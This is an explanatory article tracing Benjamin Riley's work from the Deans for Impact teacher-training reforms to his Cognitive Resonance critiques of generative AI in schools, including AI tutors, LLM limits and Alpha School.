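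The summary covers motivation, which Riley had said little about in his own case against personalized learning. It reports that pupils who work out of interest do better in the long run than those who work for rewards. It also advises teachers to help pupils "feel more in control of their learning" by encouraging them to set goals for improvement. That is close to the New Zealand advice Riley had attacked, that learners have to feel in charge, though the summary gives pupils no control over the curriculum.

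Three years later, Riley and Anderson (2018), in *The Science of Learning*, called the summary the group's most widely used resource. By the time a second edition appeared in May 2026, people had downloaded the summary more than a million times, according to Deans for Impact (2026), though downloads do not show whether anyone teaches differently. Relay, the Boston Teacher Residency and Temple University were the first members to start building the principles into their courses. Temple's dean, Gregory Anderson, described the difficulty at the launch event, saying that education professors believe they are doing a good job but often fall silent when asked for evidence.

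### Learning by Scientific Design

In 2019 Deans for Impact began Learning by Scientific Design, a larger effort to change teacher-training courses. It started with six programs and $1.5 million from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic organisation of Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan. The programs were at American University, Endicott College, Temple, the University of Missouri–St. Louis, the University of North Carolina at Charlotte and the Louisiana Resource Center for Educators, a nonprofit that certifies teachers outside universities.

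Deans for Impact first tested what trainee teachers already knew about how pupils learn. Just over 1,000 trainees took a 54-question test in autumn 2019, and *What Are Teachers Learning About the Science of Learning?* (Riley, 2020) reported an average score of 50 per cent. On a question about the branches of government, 13 per cent chose a weekly quiz and 60 per cent chose a review game. Trainees did much better on questions about prior knowledge, with 86 per cent recognising that it helps pupils fill in what a text leaves unsaid.

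Only 18 per cent of the trainees rejected the statement that people are more likely to remember information they want to remember. Riley explained that memory depends on how people process information, not on whether they want to remember it. But a pupil who wants to remember something may well study it harder, so some trainees who got this wrong may have understood more than their answers showed.

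The six programs had volunteered and were not a national sample, but Riley said scores varied so little between them that it was "not radically inappropriate" to generalise (Will, 2020, *Future Teachers Are Unfamiliar With Basic 'Learning Science,' Report Finds*).

All six then focused on one principle: pupils remember what they think about, so teachers should set tasks that make them think about meaning. Deans for Impact's 2021 results report, *Deepening Meaning and Learning*, illustrates this with two multiplication lessons. In one, children glue Cheerios to paper in four rows of five and think mostly about cereal and glue. In the other, they turn multiplication problems into diagrams and stories, which requires them to think about what multiplication is.

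Trainees studied the principle, analysed examples of teaching, revised lesson plans and rehearsed. At Charlotte, two professors redesigned three courses. In one, trainees wrote probing questions into their plans and then practised asking them in a mock classroom. The Louisiana program assigned one person to write a curriculum that several part-time instructors had previously written in pieces. It also had course instructors coach the trainees they taught.

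### Knowledge, teaching and pupils' learning

The best evidence is on what trainees knew. In spring 2021, the programs tested 785 trainees, and Deans for Impact grouped nearly all of them by how much of the new training they had received. The table shows average percentage scores on three of the six principles tested.

| Training received | Trainees | Thinking about meaning | Practice | Feedback |
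|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 58 | 50 | 81 |
| Low | 249 | 66 | 51 | 84 |
| Medium | 131 | 69 | 51 | 80 |
| High | 101 | 76 | 60 | 83 |

Scores on meaning, which every program had taught, rose steadily with training. Scores on practice, which only one program had worked on, were higher only in the most heavily trained group. Scores on feedback barely differed between groups.

Deans for Impact compared the 2021 trainees with 750 different trainees whom the programs had tested a year earlier, rather than testing the same people before and after training. The 2021 trainees who had not taken the redesigned courses scored about the same on meaning as the 2020 group, which suggests that the courses, and not some general change over the year, produced the difference. But trainees were not randomly assigned to the courses, and the group with the most training came from only two programs.

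The gains were also uneven within the principle. On a question about keeping pupils' attention on the content, 88 per cent of the most heavily trained group answered correctly, against 39 per cent of the untrained group. On another, about which teacher responses would make pupils think hard, trainees who had received the training were not significantly more likely than untrained ones in the same year to pick either of the two right answers. The most heavily trained group was better at rejecting two of the four wrong answers.

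Deans for Impact opened its report with a journalist's question about whether its work was changing how teachers will teach, and answered "yes". Test scores cannot establish that, and the evidence on teaching itself comes from observations of about 30 trainees in 2020 and 23 different ones in 2021. The pandemic had reduced the numbers. In the first year, 5 of 30 trainees reached at least the middle level for asking questions that require effortful thinking. In the second year, 14 of 23 did, but only two of them reached the top level. At least three members of the program's faculty and one Deans for Impact staff member observed each trainee, and all of them had an interest in seeing improvement. The change is large enough to take seriously, but confirming it would require a larger study with independent observers.

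The report contains no measurements of pupils' learning. Its only evidence is a comment by Acqualyn Polk, a third-grade teacher in Louisiana, who said that her pupils' pass rates had gone "way up". This is a striking gap for an organisation whose first public act was to ask the government to judge training programs by what graduates' pupils learned.

Better knowledge may not produce better teaching. Riley told Will that experienced teachers often recognise the principles as things they already do, without having studied them. He thought teaching the principles explicitly would help beginners, which is plausible, but the 2021 results do not show whether it does. Willingham also thought knowing the science was useful, but wrote that a classroom practice can succeed without matching it.

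### Durability and Riley's departure

Zeichner, the GREAT Act's chief critic, had promised to keep an open mind about Deans for Impact. He agreed that teacher training lacked good research and saw nothing wrong with deans working together. But he doubted their changes would last. "All those deans are going to be gone in a few years," he told Sawchuk. He had a precedent in the Holmes Group, an alliance of education schools that began publishing plans for reform in 1986, grew to nearly 100 members and petered out in the 1990s.

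Zeichner was right about turnover. Carole Basile, a founding member from the University of Missouri–St. Louis, had moved to Arizona State by early 2017. But her old university joined Learning by Scientific Design two years later, so its involvement did not depend on her. The 2021 results came too early to show whether the redesigned courses will outlast the professors who teach them.

In April 2022, Deans for Impact announced in *DFI announces search for next executive director* that Riley, its founder, would step down that year. Neither he nor the board gave a specific reason. Riley said he was proud of what the group had contributed, and David Chard, a founding member and the board's chair, credited him with building a capable team and a trusted reputation.

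Riley left that summer. In an interview for Deans for Impact's *A generational mission*, he compared himself to a parent who hopes his child will eventually no longer need him. Valerie Sakimura, a member of the founding team, succeeded him. By then the organisation had served leaders from more than 150 educator-preparation programs, far more than the ten in the Learning by Scientific Design network in 2021.

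## Cognitive Resonance: applying cognitive science to AI (2023–2026)

After leaving Deans for Impact in 2022, Riley did some consulting, then found his next subject in ChatGPT. It is a large language model (LLM), a system that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what text should come next. Riley spent about a year questioning leading researchers about how such systems work. He came away thinking that any reasonably educated adult could understand them through cognitive science, and by April 2024 he had founded Cognitive Resonance to try to explain them that way.

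Riley described Cognitive Resonance as a "think and do" tank and consultancy in its newsletter's first post, *Building Human Knowledge to Halt AI Hype*. He wanted to influence how people think about generative AI and what they do with it. Its *Resources* page lists workshops, consulting, talks and a free weekly newsletter. The page lists no donors, so fees presumably pay for much of the work.

### Between enthusiasm and extinction

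Riley placed himself between people who claimed that generative AI would improve every aspect of life and people who claimed that it would become sentient and wipe out humanity. He took what he called a "pragmatic perspective", seeing AI as a tool that was impressive in some respects, worrying in others, and much less mysterious than it first looked.

That is a fair account of the enthusiasts but not of the people who fear extinction. Most of the researchers among them worry that a very capable system could pursue goals its makers never intended, whether or not it is sentient, so Riley's usual point that an LLM has no mind behind its words does not address their worry. A better answer would be that LLMs will never become capable enough to be dangerous, and he came close to arguing that in 2025.

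### The pen and the crayon

Riley first published a test of an AI tutor in April 2024, in Education Next's *Generative AI in Education*. He began the piece with Thomas Edison's 1913 prediction that films would make school books obsolete within a decade, and compared it with Bill Gates's April 2023 forecast that AI would be as good as any human tutor within 18 months.

He then tried Khanmigo, a chatbot tutor that the nonprofit Khan Academy was marketing to schools, on an algebra problem. A pen and a crayon together cost $2.50, and the crayon costs $2 less than the pen. If the pen costs P, the crayon costs P − 2, so:

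P + (P − 2) = 2.50

The left side simplifies to 2P − 2. Adding 2 to both sides gives 2P = 4.50, so the pen costs $2.25 and the crayon costs 25 cents. Riley played the pupil and solved most of the problem, but Khanmigo kept questioning correct steps. It eventually asked him to rethink whether 2 + 2.5 equals 4.5, according to Greg Toppo of the education news site The 74, who interviewed him that July.

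Riley called this "anti-learning", because the tutor was correcting mistakes the pupil had not made. He could ignore the corrections, but a 13-year-old learning algebra for the first time might abandon a correct method.

Riley also concluded more broadly that teachers need what psychologists call a theory of mind, the ability to work out what another person knows, wants and misunderstands. He argued that because an LLM only predicts text, Khanmigo could not consider what he was thinking, and the conversation was an illusion.

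The test is better evidence that Khanmigo was unreliable than that it lacked a theory of mind, because a person who understands other people well can still get a sum wrong. Riley's stronger evidence is that Khanmigo kept hinting at an error without identifying one, no matter how he explained himself. But a tutor that had miscalculated might do the same.

Khan Academy told Toppo that Khanmigo "occasionally makes mistakes, which we expected", and that it now used a calculator for numerical problems. A calculator should prevent many numerical errors, but it does not help a tutor find out why a pupil has gone wrong, which was Riley's deeper complaint.

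Nobody in this exchange knew how often Khanmigo failed. The transcript that Riley published could have come from a tutor that fails in one conversation in a hundred or from one that fails in half of them. Measuring the failure rate would require choosing a large set of problems in advance, testing Khanmigo on all of them and counting the failures. Riley expected critics to accuse him of cherry-picking and conceded that both sides were "arguing in the dark".

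### Effort, and who avoids it

Riley's main objection to AI tutors is that people avoid hard thinking when they can, which he had also argued against self-paced learning. The objection would apply even if the tutors never made a mistake. He told Toppo that pupils need an impatient teacher who finds out what they know and pushes them further, in contrast to the infinitely patient teacher whose prospect the investor Marc Andreessen had praised.

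Riley worried most about pupils who already struggled. Writing is hardest for them, so they are the most tempted to let a chatbot do it. If they do, they practise less and learn less, which makes the next task harder. He expected successful pupils, many of whom enjoy thinking, to resist, and the gap between the two groups to widen as a result.

The 74 ran a headline calling AI an ed-tech promise "destined to fail", and Robin Lake of the Center for Reinventing Public Education wrote an essay in reply. Riley answered with an open letter, *AI is not doomed to fail in education* (2024). He said he had not written the headline and that such a claim made no more sense about AI than about computers. But he had told Toppo that "for the same reasons it failed before, it will fail again". The two statements are consistent only if "it" meant the old plan to personalize learning rather than AI in general,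 and the interview reads that way.

### *Education Hazards of Generative AI*

On 7 August 2024, a week after the open letter, Cognitive Resonance published its first report, *Education Hazards of Generative AI* (Riley and Bruno, 2024). Riley wrote it with Paul Bruno, by then at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, who had also helped with *The Science of Learning*. Like that earlier work, it explains the science plainly and describes the practical implications for schools. Riley and Bruno warned that people who misunderstand how chatbots work will use them for tasks that chatbots do badly. They accepted that LLMs had promising uses in education and called their guide "far from comprehensive". Willingham and others commented on drafts. People have since downloaded the guide more than 25,000 times.

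Riley was more definite that day in an interview with Langreo (2024), *Don’t Buy the AI Hype, Learning Expert Warns*. Tutoring was his biggest concern, and he said AI tools were "absolutely not going to be effective at that". He did not object to a teacher asking for a lesson plan and deciding how much of it to use, and he thought LLMs were good at translating materials for pupils who were learning English. By AI literacy he meant knowing how the technology works, why its answers can be false and how it harms the environment, rather than learning to write prompts.

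His condition about lesson plans was sensible. Aniefuna's *What Happens When AI Suggests Minecraft for a Lesson on Circles?* (2026) describes a study in which a chatbot recommended Minecraft, a game whose world is made of square blocks, for teaching radius and diameter. A teacher will notice the problem at once, but a pupil working alone may not.

### What the evidence showed

In April 2024 Riley wrote that there was "zero rigorous evidence" that such tools were improving learning at scale. By August he could cite a randomized trial by researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, in which high-school mathematics pupils who used ChatGPT learned less than pupils without it. He called the result "completely predictable", since a pupil who relies on the tool does less of the thinking. But the harm depended on how the tool worked. In the same trial, pupils who used a version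 that gave hints instead of answers did about as well afterwards as those without AI.

Education Week later reported on a review of emerging research in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* Some uses of AI looked more promising than others, but almost all came with caveats.

That falls well short of the proof of benefit at scale that Riley had found missing. His reasoning about effort also correctly predicted that pupils would learn less from a chatbot that did the work for them. His flat dismissal of AI tutoring is harder to defend, because the version that gave hints did not do the same harm, though it did not clearly help either.

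### A harder line

Riley had told Toppo that he was "not a Luddite" and was looking for a middle ground. The titles in his Cognitive Resonance newsletter became more combative in 2025. In April he published *Battle lines being drawn*, subtitled "A roll call of those in US education aligning with technofascism". In May he published *AI will not revolutionize education*, a title close to the headline he had disowned the previous summer. When he appeared on The ERRR Podcast that year to talk about AI in schools, the host warned listeners that the episode went "much wider in scope than usual" because of global politics.

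The change was gradual. Riley had already titled a 2024 post *Resist the AI guidance you are being given*, and had told Langreo that AI would throw "more fuel onto the technological fire of society" when democracy was already at risk. His political and cognitive arguments still need separate evidence, because an education leader's choice of allies doesn't show whether a chatbot can teach fractions.

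In July 2025, Riley returned to the charge of cherry-picking in *Adopt the adversarial attitude toward AI*, now denying that focusing on an LLM's failures was cherry-picking. He is right if the aim is to find out whether a tool is safe to give to children, since safety testers look for failures on purpose. But a list of failures doesn't show how common they are.

### "Large language mistake"

In a November 2025 essay for The Verge, Riley argued that the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini had confused language with thought. These companies hope to reach artificial general intelligence, AI that equals or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. But their systems are all models of language, Riley wrote in the essay's opening, which beSpacific reprinted in *Large language mistake*.

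Riley relied on a 2024 commentary in Nature by the neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues. Landymore summarised the evidence in *Large Language Models Will Never Be Intelligent, Expert Says*. Brain scans show that people use different brain regions for language and mathematics. Some people who have lost their language can still solve mathematical problems, follow nonverbal instructions and understand other people's emotions. Human thought is therefore largely independent of language, and Riley concluded that better language models would not match human intelligence.

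He also argued that people create new knowledge when they become dissatisfied with the ideas they have, and that an LLM cannot be dissatisfied with its training data. It might "remix and recycle our knowledge in interesting ways", but it would remain "a dead-metaphor machine".

By Riley's account, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the psychologist Alison Gopnik praised the essay, and a federal district court cited it within days.

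The most direct rebuttal is *The Larger Language Mistake*, a Substack reply that accepts the neuroscience but rejects the inference. Fedorenko and colleagues wrote that language "reflects, rather than gives rise to" the sophistication of human thought. To reflect thought, language has to share some of its structure. If people's sentences carry the structure of their reasoning, a system that learns from enough sentences may learn to reason, even though people reason outside the brain's language areas.

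This objection succeeds because the patients show only that people can think without language. Riley needed to show that a machine cannot learn to think from language, which is a separate claim. He also treated prediction as the opposite of thought, which some writers dispute. In *When it Comes to AI*, Newport described James Somers's argument in The New Yorker that thinking may itself consist of using a compressed model of the world to predict what comes next.

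Riley replied to such critics that much human knowledge is tacit. People know how to ride a bicycle or play an instrument without being able to put it into words, so written language is a large but limited store of what they know. The Substack critic answered that a sufficiently detailed description would let a reader infer what riding involves. Riley's argument is stronger, since nobody learns to ride from a description. It shows that there are limits to what a model can learn from text, but it doesn't show that a model cannot learn to reason.

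He then restated his position more cautiously: "scaling up linguistic data will not be sufficient to deliver omniscient robots". This claim is much easier to defend than the essay's, and most of his critics could accept it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

A hard test came a year later, in August 2026, when Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* reported that its AI model Claude had attempted the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. Claude failed, but improved a long-standing result on a related problem. In *AI is turning math into a science*, Cutts (2026) described how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the hypothesis in November. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

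This is very hard to reconcile with the view that an LLM only emulates the communicative function of language. Mathematicians had failed to find a proof for more than 160 years, so Claude could not have copied one from its training data, and the computer check rules out the possibility that the proof is fluent nonsense. If Claude was remixing, then remixing is enough for some of the hardest reasoning anyone has attempted.

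Riley could point out that Alpöge guided the early approach. He could also point out that Riemann had posed the problem in terms mathematicians already understood, so solving it was not the kind of conceptual revolution Riley had in mind. Finally, developers now also train models by rewarding correct answers, so the proof does not show that more text alone would have been enough. This last reply defends the cautious version of his claim but not the essay, which had named Claude among the systems it dismissed.

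Cutts's view is closer to Riley's idea of a tool. She writes that mathematicians used to be both telescope and astronomer, and that AI is separating the two. In this view, people still choose where to look and try to understand what they find. Riley does not appear to have publicly responded to the proof.

### Alpha School

Riley had spent much of that autumn on Alpha School, a small private network where pupils study academic subjects through software. He put its cost at about $50,000 a year and had previously given it little attention because so few families could afford it. In *SPECIAL REPORT*, published on 8 September 2026, he described its high-school "boot camp", drawing largely on pupils' own posts. He reported that the school monitored pupils' bodies with sensors and required them to post daily on X and attract 100 followers within eight weeks.

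In *Third time's the charm*, the education blogger Pedro De Bruyckere (2026) says he at first thought Riley was exaggerating. He then found that Alpha's own website confirmed the most extraordinary parts of Riley's account, including an exercise in which pupils try to keep their heart rate calm while their parents criticise them.

*Index to The Alpha File* (2026) lists the seven reports Riley had published by late October. In the later ones, he reports more serious allegations, that one pupil went to hospital with concussion during a wilderness exercise and that staff confiscated pupils' medical supplies, including epi-pens. These allegations are based on Riley's own reporting, some of it from anonymous sources. He also published an interview with a former pupil whose experience had been generally favourable. Riley accused Alpha employees of defaming him over the reports, and his lawyers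 sent the school a cease-and-desist letter.

The New York Times obtained test data from the school, and Riley quoted the results in *The future of education isn’t here* (2026). Alpha advertised that its pupils learned twice as fast as normal, but only 42 per cent did so in both mathematics and reading. As Riley said, that disproves the advertisement as a promise to every family. Without a comparison group, though, we can't tell whether the same children would have learned more or less elsewhere.

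Riley now wanted to "smash" what he saw as Silicon Valley's project to replace teachers with technology, and to put "humane schooling" in its place. Others debated whether schools should ban AI altogether. Renteria, in *Pause AI in Schools. But Not Before You Do This First* (2026), compared bans to abstinence-only sex education and predicted that pupils would use AI anyway. That is a good reason to teach pupils about AI, as Riley also wanted, but it doesn't justify using AI as their teacher. Casap, in *Will Kids Pay the Price for AI Panic?* (2026), warned that blanket bans could deprive pupils of useful tools such as New Mexico's AI reading screener. In his 2014 Wellington memo, Riley had himself recommended software for assessing pupils.

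### What feels natural

In *Seeing like a school* (7 December 2026), Riley retold the historian James C. Scott's story of German foresters who cleared away everything except profitable timber. The first yields were impressive, but the second generation of trees grew much smaller because the foresters had disrupted relationships they did not understand among soil, fungi and animals. Riley thought that educational technology did something similar to schools by stripping out human variety. He recalled a perfect spring day at a brewery in Austin, when every table outside was full and almost nobody sat indoors. He wrote that learning from other people "just feels natural" and that people will always prefer it.

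In his commentary on *Seeing like a school*, Downes (2026) objected that nobody has a good definition of "natural", and that being natural doesn't make something good. He agreed with Riley that people learn by changing one another, but thought this was because learning requires diversity and experience.

Riley's claim about preference also seems to conflict with his fear in 2024 that struggling pupils would find chatbots hard to resist. The two can both be true if pupils want a person's help when they are trying to learn but turn to a machine when they are trying to avoid learning. In that case, preferring people will not protect the pupils he was most worried about.
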